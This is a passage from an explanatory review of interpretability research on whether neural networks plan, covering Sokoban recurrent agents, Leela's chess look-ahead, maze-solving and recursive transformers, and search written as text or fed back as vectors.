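Their interventions were also more demanding, because they tried to change moves at random points in difficult levels. Editing the box plan produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked, excluding those that would immediately trap the box. Editing the agent's walking plan had little effect, with 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. The table above reports 98.8%, but the walking levels there involved long stretches without a push. The FAR.AI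 team later concluded that the walking plan controls the agent only when it isn't pushing a box.

Six extra thinking steps raised this agent's success rate by 4.7%. In some of the newly solved levels, it had previously pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and the extra steps prevented that mistake.

The agent also learned to wait without being told to, sometimes by walking in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first five steps. At the start of a cycle, the box plan was worse than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them.

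Two interventions support the idea that moving in cycles gives the agent more time to plan. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made exactly the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents did so, but the total time they spent on cycles and waiting hardly changed. Some cycles are probably still accidents, since the plan improves no faster during them than at other times.

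Besides using repeated ticks, the DRC can gain thinking time by continuing a plan from one move to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) isolated this second effect in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They compared Sokoban agents that carried memory over between moves with agents that did not, at roughly equal compute. All the agents ran through their layers once per move, with no extra ticks. With the least compute, the best agent with carried memory had four layers, while the best without it had eight and still scored much lower. With the most compute, agents without carried memory were still improving at 16 layers, while the others gained nothing beyond two to four.

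Anokhin and colleagues then applied the kind of probe Bush and colleagues used to two agents that carry memory between steps. At the start, more of the four-layer agent's future moves could be decoded, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and their final scores were almost identical. The two-layer agent apparently finishes planning after it starts moving, which works in Sokoban as long as the first few moves are harmless.

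### How the network stores and extends a path

Probes show what a network represents, but not how it computes those representations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights of the FAR.AI agent. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. Each of the resulting 96 channels is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, forming a kind of map.

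The researchers inspected every channel and found that many directly represent movement in one direction. If a "box right" channel is highly active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square. The researchers call these path channels and count 59 of them, including some that combine several directions. Some are short-term and hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and hold later moves. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, and then appears in a short-term one.

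To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier ticks and let the network recompute it from the current picture alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels directly. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, a little better than the earlier probe. Editing the walking channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Editing the channels that hold only the next move worked almost every time, but those channels are so close to the output that this is weak evidence of planning.

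A path grows because the kernels between path channels encode where a push leads. Take a single row of squares and the "box right" channel, and leave out the memory's gates. In simplified form, the activation $r$ at square $x$ changes like this from one update to the next:

$r_{n+1}(x)\approx r_n(x)+a\,r_n(x-1)+b\,r_n(x+1)-c(x)$

The $a$ term extends the plan forwards, because a push right from square $x-1$ leaves the box on $x$, where the next push would begin. The $b$ term extends it backwards, because a box must reach $x+1$ before it can be pushed from there. The last term, $c(x)$, is a stopping signal from walls and targets.

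Suppose the box is on square 1 and the target is on square 7. The layers that process the image activate square 1, where the first push would start, and square 6, where the last one would. After one update, squares 2 and 5 are active too, and a second update completes the route by activating squares 3 and 4. Other kernels produce turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend the route in a straight line, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

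The same kernels can also remove a path. If there is a wall on square 4, the stopping signal makes the activation there negative. The backward term then spreads the negative value to square 3, then to square 2, until it has erased the route from the box. This is a form of backtracking, although the network never goes back to an earlier position and tries again.

When two routes are possible, the short-term channels compete. In one level, the box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down, and both appear at the first tick. At the box's square, each direction's channel suppresses the others, and "down" wins because its own connections are slightly stronger. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

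A test on larger boards also supports this account. In 2024, the team had replaced the agent's final network, which accepts only 10×10 boards, with a simpler readout. The agent could then solve some larger levels, including one of 13×17, but it failed in long zigzag corridors on every board of 16×16 or larger, regardless of its thinking time. After identifying the extension kernels, the researchers multiplied them by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40×40 level. This is only one level, but the change follows directly from the proposed mechanism, in which stronger kernels should sustain longer paths.

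### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The main dispute is whether the agent judges outcomes or only extends plausible paths, and the FAR.AI researchers have taken both positions. In 2024, they defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. A probe for the value of each plan had failed, and they had not found several plans represented at the same time. The levels on which the DRC needed more thinking time also did not match those on which A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

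In 2025, they presented the same agent as an example of a mesa-optimiser, a learned network that itself optimises for an objective. By then they had seen two routes coexist and compete. They also argued that a path channel's activation works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the strongest route wins.

Every step reduces the reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but in the path channels it doesn't. The agent usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. A conventional planner that compared expected rewards would not have this weakness.

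Bush and colleagues offer better evidence of evaluation in the corridor level. The box could fit through the corridor, but the agent would be unable to reach the right side of the box to push it. Negative activation spreading from a wall doesn't obviously explain why the plan changed. The 2024 interventions also suggest evaluation, because the agent tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box.

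Other observations fit the growth of plausible paths at least as well. Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, so no box could move, and routes from boxes to targets still appeared. They take this as a sign that the agent searches for ways to connect boxes with targets. It also shows that the routes can form without any check that a player is there to push the boxes. In some of these levels, the finished plan later disappeared, and they can't explain why.

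The agent seems to check whether a route is feasible, but there is little sign that it predicts how much reward each route would earn. Checking feasibility is enough to count as search, in the sense of examining several continuations to find one that reaches a goal. Calling the agent a mesa-optimiser also requires treating the strength of a path as an objective, and the evidence for that is mostly an analogy.

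### One game and a few related agents

The three papers that look inside the DRC are not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three and two of them analyse the same trained network. However, the FAR.AI team also found extension kernels and competition between channels in four other networks that differed only in their random seed, so the mechanism does not seem to be specific to that one network.

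In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) report a partial replication by AI systems. They gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. Over three runs, the group recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings on a list drawn up beforehand. It did best on the probing results, did less well on how plans form and on interventions, and missed the bidirectional search. The replication was not fully independent, because Stephen Chung is also an author of the original study. Nor was the scoring, because GPT-5.5 did it and had also run one of the agents and written the final reports, although a blinded expert assessment largely agreed with its scores. The agents had no web access, but their underlying models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. Such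 exposure can't fully explain the result, because simpler systems built on the same models recovered no more than 19.2% of the list.

A more serious objection is that the architecture suits the game. Sokoban takes place on a grid, a push moves a box by one square, and the rules are the same everywhere. A ConvLSTM has a memory cell for every square, passes information between neighbouring squares and applies the same kernel at each one. The designers chose a structure in which extending a path by one square is easy to learn, although they did not write a planner. The flat LSTM's poor results suggest that this structure helped a great deal.

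Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a ResNet, which has no memory. They have preliminary probing results from Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, but it is played on a grid, like Sokoban. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues had tested the DRC on five Atari games that reward planning, and it set new records on three, but they measured only its scores.

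## Transformers trained to act: chess and maze navigation

The Sokoban results do not show how much of the agents' planning came from training by reward and how much from their architecture. Researchers have also looked for planning in transformers that choose actions, including one that plays chess and one that navigates unfamiliar mazes, neither of which learned from reward alone.

The chess transformer is part of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it chooses a move in one forward pass. A slightly smaller version playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.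 The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token that can attend to all the others, so researchers can look for information about a future move at the squares it involves.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A network can choose many good chess moves using rules of thumb. To find positions where that was unlikely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a list of the best following moves for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second.

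The researchers discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the smaller network to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the continuation was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The findings therefore apply to hard tactical positions that Leela solves, mostly those where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move. This often happens because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. The pattern appears in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, and most of the effects were weaker in puzzles without it.

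### From h4 back to g6

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should represent the rook's later move to h4.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a second version of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the tests would pick up whatever Leela does beyond simple rules. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

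In the knight puzzle, the two versions differ at h6. Patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers, while patching h4 had the largest effect in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

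The square of the opponent's reply was not important in this way, even when it differed from the first move's square. This may be because the replies are obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the solver's move look any worse.

One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, which would be from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight linking those two destinations to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move to an earlier one, though this happens within one forward pass.

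Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 attend mainly along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving that move's destination square through the heads that matched the moving piece. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

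*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) found that in a later model such heads follow their piece's movement pattern even when that piece is no longer on the board. This would help with a piece that has not yet reached its square, but it also suggests that the heads have general uses besides look-ahead. Some heads follow the pattern only approximately. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) shows one that apparently treats a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is not a knight's move.

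Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move, given the square where the first one lands. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy was this high partly because they had chosen puzzles with one clear continuation that Leela could solve.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth. A probe of this network predicted the seventh move's destination better than a probe of an untrained network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead near that move.

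The evidence for the fifth move is stronger but depends on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect when the opponent had just captured the solver's piece and the solver then moved to a different square, but hardly any when the solver moved to the square the opponent had just moved to. L12H12 responded to the same patterns at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several distances. But no single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, so it is less clear how Leela solves those.

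Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz looked for signs that Leela also represents alternative lines, using 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves to which Leela gave about the same probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Attention head L12H12 also seemed to carry information back within each line separately.

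This is closer to search than the two candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because information about where each line leads affects which one Leela chooses. It doesn't show that Leela has a separate step for comparing the lines, because the two first moves share nearly all the probability, so anything that weakens one favours the other.

Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela might have learned, for instance, that a knight sacrifice often works when a rook can reach a certain square, without working through the sequence of moves. Cruz suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules, where patterns learned from ordinary games might mislead it.

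### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

Leela doesn't always play the right move, even when it has looked ahead to it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, switched off the network's later layers to see which move it would choose at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles selected much as in the earlier work, some intermediate layer chose the correct move but the full network did not.

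Leela still showed signs of look-ahead in puzzles it got wrong. The third move's square mattered in the middle layers, L12H12 carried information back from it, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. However, of the puzzles Leela got wrong, the researchers kept only those in which it could find the solver's remaining moves once the earlier ones had been played.

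About 87% of the rejected solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the solution. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same steering raised its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it made some correct answers wrong. The final move therefore depends on both the look-ahead and how the later layers weigh its results.

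### A network taught by a search program

The main difficulty in interpreting Leela is that its training data came from a program that searches. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes how this works. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the likely result from there, and the program uses the estimate to update every move on the line. It then repeats the process, at each position following the move with the highest value of

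$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$

Here $Q$ is the average of the estimates found so far after the move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to the position before the move, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the network gave a high probability and moves the search has seldom tried. After many repetitions, the program plays the move with the most visits.

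Those visits also become the network's training target. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $a$, training minimises

$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\log p(a)$

Suppose the network gives the knight sacrifice a probability of only 10%, but the search finds the checkmate and makes 540 of its 600 visits to that move, so the training target is 90%. Training then pushes the network to produce in one pass an answer that took the program hundreds of evaluations to find.

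Jenner and colleagues confirm that their version of Leela learned by supervised training on searches run with an earlier model. Monroe and Chalmers, who trained Leela's transformers, report that the largest of their later models learned from 500 million games, in which the program had searched 600 nodes (positions in the search tree) per move.

A transformer can become very strong at chess by imitating the results of search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with up to 270 million parameters on evaluations from Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. Without explicit search, the resulting player reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. Jenner and colleagues think this player might also look ahead internally, but they did not study it.

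So Leela may have learned the results of search. Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain its performance on the puzzles, since Sandmann and colleagues think the positions where Leela rejects the solution almost certainly never appeared in training. The training target also covers only the immediate move, so it doesn't directly teach the network to represent the third move. The patching results are still good evidence that Leela uses information about later moves.

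But these results don't show that learning to act causes a transformer to look ahead. Every training target summarised a search through future positions, which may be why the transformer learned to look ahead. A transformer trained only on wins and losses might not learn to do so.

Leela's architecture also helps, because it gives each square a code marking the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. This builds in part of the geometry of chess, much as the Sokoban agents' memory was laid out like the board.

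### Finding a goal from remembered steps

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to explore new environments "in context", meaning it adapts to each one from its input while its parameters stay fixed. The input lists an exploring agent's steps, each with a place, an action, the next place and any reward. The network then receives its current place and chooses an action.

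Unlike the networks that solved mazes from a written description, this one has to infer the layout from experience. Every place is a vector of ten numbers that the network has never seen before. The task comes from reinforcement learning, but the network learned from examples labeled with the best action, not from reward.

The network learned two kinds of environment, an open 5×5 grid and a branching maze. In the grid, it performed almost as well as possible once its input included one visit to the goal. In over 60% of tests it took a shortcut that the exploring agent had not shown it, compared with 2% for random actions. In the maze, the network could stay put, go back towards the root or enter either of two branches. At test time, the maze had seven levels and 127 places.

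Standard model-free learning would give each place a value based on the reward the agent can expect from there. In the branching mazes, decoders could recover reliable values only within two or three steps of the goal, which is too short a range to guide the whole journey. In the grid, the decoded values fitted straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed to reach it.

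Step-by-step planning didn't explain the results either, since the network could still choose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its attention from the current location to the remembered steps between there and the goal.

The proposed strategy differs for each task. In the grid, the network arranges the remembered places by position, works out the angle from its current place to the goal, and moves in that direction. This works in an open grid but would fail in a maze with deep dead ends.

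In the branching maze, the network needs to enter a branch at only six of the 127 places. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the root. The network seems to mark the remembered steps on the path from the root to the goal, storing each mark at that step's token. When it acts, it checks whether the steps involving its current place are marked. If they are, it uses them to choose the branch. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root.

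Tests that restricted the network's attention support this account. The network's choice was unaffected when its last layer could attend only to remembered steps involving the current place, but its performance suffered when steps on the path were also excluded. A more direct test would be to move the mark to another branch and see whether the network follows it.

If this account is right, the network still works out a route, at earlier tokens, and stores the result. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-searching network also prepared partial paths at earlier tokens, but it had to join them when it chose a move. The evidence against step-by-step planning in the branching maze therefore applies to the moment of decision and doesn't rule out planning while the network processes its memories.

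### No reward-trained transformer to compare

Leela is trained to imitate the results of a search, and the maze network is trained to imitate the best actions. Neither can show whether training on reward alone would lead a transformer to plan, as it led the recurrent DRC agent to plan in Sokoban. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine planning inside a transformer trained by reward alone on Sokoban or a similar puzzle. The closest work, by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues, focuses on the DRC.

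## Transformers given more steps: repeated layers and search written out as text

A transformer that needs more steps than it has layers can get them in three ways. It can run the same layers repeatedly, which makes it recurrent and works much like the ticks of the Sokoban agents. It can write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. Or it can combine features of both by feeding vectors back to itself instead of words. All three make longer searches possible. In some of these experiments the training data includes example searches, while in others the data contains only correct answers and the network has to learn a method from those.

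### Small recurrent transformers on 30×30 mazes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained a transformer with 27 million parameters on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares and tested it on another 1,000. In every maze, the shortest route was longer than 110 squares. The network receives the whole grid, one token per square, and outputs the grid with the route marked rather than writing the route move by move.

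The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two four-layer modules, each with its own state. If $x$ is the encoded maze, the modules update their states like this:

$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L+z_H+x),\qquad z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H+z_L)$

The low-level module updates $z_L$ twice, then the high-level module updates $z_H$ once. Two of these cycles make a segment, or 24 layers of computation. The network runs up to 16 segments, or 384 layers. In training, it gives a complete answer after every segment and learns from the errors. The next segment continues from the same states, but training does not backpropagate into earlier segments, which saves memory.

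HRM solved 74.5% of the test mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same mazes but limited to one forward pass, solved none.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, uses the result to revise the answer, and repeats. TRM solved 85.3% of the mazes, while a version without attention solved none.

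Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, later found a fault in TRM's code for enlarging the training set with rotated and reflected mazes. When a maze has several shortest routes, only the one returned by the dataset's search program counts as correct. Rotating a maze together with its route can produce a route the program would not have returned for the rotated maze, so the training labels contradict one another. TRM solved 11.7% of mazes after training on these labels, compared with 84.6% after training on the original mazes alone. The second figure is close to the published 85.3%, so the published model may not have used the faulty labels, although Jolicoeur-Martineau reports using rotations and reflections.

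With corrected labels, TRM did much better. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved, with the last two rows averaging the best checkpoints of two training runs:

| Network | Parameters | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 74.5 |
| TRM, as published | 7 million | 85.3 |
| TRM, corrected labels | 6.8 million | 94.5 |
| STRM (Glass and colleagues' simpler version) | 6.8 million | 94.2 |

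Even these scores may be too low, because the benchmark can mark a different but equally valid route as wrong, as *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Another small recursive network, in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), solved 99.90% of 1,000 test mazes.

Nolte and colleagues' eight-million-parameter network solved 93.8% of its 30×30 mazes without repeated layers, after training on 100,000 mazes instead of 1,000. The ordinary transformer's score of zero therefore doesn't show that large mazes require repeated layers. The comparison is rough, because Nolte's mazes had no loops and the network wrote its route one square at a time, but it suggests that the main advantage of HRM and TRM is that they need little training data.

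### What produces the gain

Wang and colleagues modelled HRM on the brain. They describe its high-level module as a slow, abstract planner and its low-level module as a fast worker. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) treats this division as a hypothesis, because a module's label does not determine how far across a maze its updates reach.

The repetition seems to matter more than the hierarchy, although most of the evidence comes from other puzzles. In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, published an analysis of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the two-module design made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size, while the outer loop of repeated segments made a large difference. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of the analysis, learning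 over repeated segments raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchical recursion inside each segment raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion on Sudoku. Networks that repeatedly refined the same puzzle kept improving over 16 steps, while the others did not improve. A recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

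TRM's own tests had pointed the other way, because merging its two states into one lowered its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues found a way round this. Their single-state network, STRM, mixes each new output $o$ into the state $s$ gradually:

$s\leftarrow(1-a)\,s+a\,o$

The rate $a$ differs between the numbers in the state, so some change completely at every step and others change slowly. The network reads its answer only from the slower half. Without this averaging, a single-state network fitted over 99% of its training Sudokus but solved only 55% of new ones. A second state therefore seems to help mainly by preventing overfitting, which slow averaging can also do.

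It is less clear what these networks do in a maze. When Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate answers, the model appeared to trace several paths at once and then remove blocked or inefficient ones, but they leave open which algorithm produces this. Rodrigues and Kang found that maze routes largely settle after the first update, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM nearly always reaches its solution in very early segments.

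A segment has only 24 layers, so if a route of more than 110 squares is in place after one segment, the network can't have built it by adding one square per layer, even from both ends at once. It might instead join stretches of route in parallel or fill in dead ends, but nobody has tested for either.

Interventions do show that HRM uses its internal states. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid routes fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. They also trained probes that could read properties such as whether a square belonged to the route. But erasing the directions the probes used had about the same effect as erasing random ones, so the probes did not reveal the mechanism.

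### Running more loops on larger problems

Because the layers repeat, researchers can run a trained network for longer without adding parameters. STRM was trained with up to 16 segments, and it solved 91.2% of difficult test Sudokus with 16 and 96.7% with 64. Those puzzles were no larger than the ones in training. A harder test is whether extra loops let a network follow longer paths than those in its training data.

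In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a recurrent transformer learned to decide whether one vertex of a graph can be reached from another. It was trained on distances of one to five edges, with five to eight repetitions. It could handle distances of up to eight edges if it had at least as many repetitions as edges, but its accuracy was at chance if it had fewer. This fits a search that advances about one edge per repetition, rather than path merging, which can double the distance covered each time.

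The pace can also vary between loops. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block to take eight steps in six loops along a graph where each vertex leads to just one other. The block advanced quickly in some loops and slowly in others, and its answer then remained stable when it ran for extra loops.

Extra loops can also do harm. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer that marks which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected. After $t$ loops, its output is

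$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,(P^{3^t}-E)$

Multiplying by $P$ spreads a mark from each vertex to its neighbours, so $P^{3^t}$ spreads it up to $3^t$ edges away, and each loop triples that distance. $E$ is a matrix in which every pair of vertices looks equally connected. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, $E$ would cancel out, so extra loops would do no harm. But the marks have not finished spreading when the training loops end, and a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 reduces the resulting error.

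That small bias compounds when the network runs for more loops. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the informative part of the output keeps 88% of its strength after three loops but less than 3% after six. Eventually, unconnected vertices look connected. In one experiment, a network trained with three loops on paths of four vertices correctly marked every pair on paths of 16 vertices when it ran for six loops, but made mistakes with fewer or more loops. Training with more loops widened the range of loop counts that worked.

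The best evidence of this kind from mazes comes from a recurrent convolutional network, which is closer to the Sokoban agents than to a transformer. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) studied one trained on 9×9 mazes. The network's answer for a square settled after an average of 6.2 repetitions on mazes of that size and 19.7 on 33×33 mazes. It solved each of 32 small mazes at any point between 25 and 120 repetitions, so extra repetitions don't necessarily spoil a correct answer.

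Repeated layers make a long search easier to carry out because the network needs to learn each step only once, but learning that step can still be difficult. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), recurrent transformers had to chain facts stored in their parameters, and chaining more than two generally required a curriculum that introduced longer chains only after the network had learned shorter ones.

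### Learning to write out a search

The second way to get more steps is to write them down. Two systems from 2024 learned this by imitating conventional search programs.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on written records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly explores from the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. If the estimate is never too high, the first route it completes is a shortest one.

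Each training text contained a puzzle, then the steps A* took, then the solution. This work produced the search-trained network in the earlier comparison with Nolte and colleagues' mazes.

The researchers then had the trained network write several searches for each puzzle, kept shorter ones that still ended in an optimal solution, and trained it further on those. The resulting model, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A*. By then it had improved on A*, the method it had been taught, and was no longer strictly copying it. It may have learned to recognise some useless branches within a forward pass and so left them out of its text.

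In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on searches written out as text, including mistakes and backtracking. The task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, a search might try 7 − 3 = 4, find that 4 and 2 can't make 13, go back, and try 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 + 7 = 13. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

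A correct solution leaves out most of the work of finding it. In the Countdown example, a model trained to write only "2 × 3 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13" has to choose the first step without first writing anything down to help. A model that can write a wrong step and then reverse it needs much less lookahead. Xu and colleagues' models similarly handled star graphs of depth 20 once they could write the route back from the goal.

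The number of layers still matters when a transformer writes out its search, because the network has to work out each step. For written depth-first search on graphs with many edges, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a one-layer transformer needs a representation whose size grows at least as fast as $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of vertices. With two layers, growth of $N\log N$ is enough.

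### Reasoning models on mazes

Today's reasoning models also write long chains of thought, and are trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers. In mid-2025, Wang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek R1, o3-mini-high and Claude 3.7 scored zero on 30×30 mazes, while HRM solved about three-quarters of them. HRM had trained on 1,000 such mazes, whereas the language models had no special training for them.

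Those scores no longer describe what such models can do with mazes, since GPT-5.5 scored 96% in *From Pixels to BFS*. The two sets of mazes differ, so the change from zero doesn't measure progress on one test. GPT-5.5 also wrote out its search as text, so its score doesn't show how far ahead it can plan in one forward pass.

It also does not show that reinforcement learning led the model to discover search. Language models are first trained on textbooks, program code and worked solutions, which contain many descriptions of breadth-first search. Reinforcement learning may have taught GPT-5.5 when to use a method that was already in its training text. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know what was in that text, or train a model from scratch on text with no searches in it.

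### Feeding back vectors instead of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. A language model normally reduces its final vector to a single token, which becomes the next input. Coconut instead feeds the vector itself back in. After several such steps, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

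ProsQA is a set of graph problems written as sentences such as "Every wumpus is a vumpus". The model has to decide which of two categories is reachable from a starting point. GPT-2 with Coconut answered 97.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 77.5% for GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning in words.

Their explanation is that one vector can hold several branches of a search. A written token has to name one next vertex, but a vector can be a sum of the vectors for many. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could function. If $V_t$ is the set of vertices within $t$ edges of the start, and $u_v$ is the vector that stands for vertex $v$, the model feeds back

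$z_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_t|}}\sum_{v\in V_t}u_v$

In the five-edge graph from the section on graph search (4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3), a search from 8 would begin with a vector combining 8, 3 and 4. The second vector would add 6 and 1, which is enough to show that 6 can be reached and 2 cannot. At each step, attention finds every edge that starts at a vertex in the current vector and adds the vertex it leads to. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this in as many steps as the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest distances between its vertices. For transformers that write tokens, the best known method needed a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of vertices.

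The proof shows that a vector can carry a search in this way, but Coconut's score is weak evidence that its vectors do. The model first trained with written reasoning steps, which the researchers gradually replaced with vectors. Accuracy fell to 76.1% without this curriculum, but was still 96.6% when they kept the curriculum and used meaningless pause tokens instead of vectors. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from gradually removing the written steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* reports that later work has also found patterns that look like several branches in models that feed no vectors back as input, and that these patterns do not always affect the answer.

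### Search that nobody demonstrated

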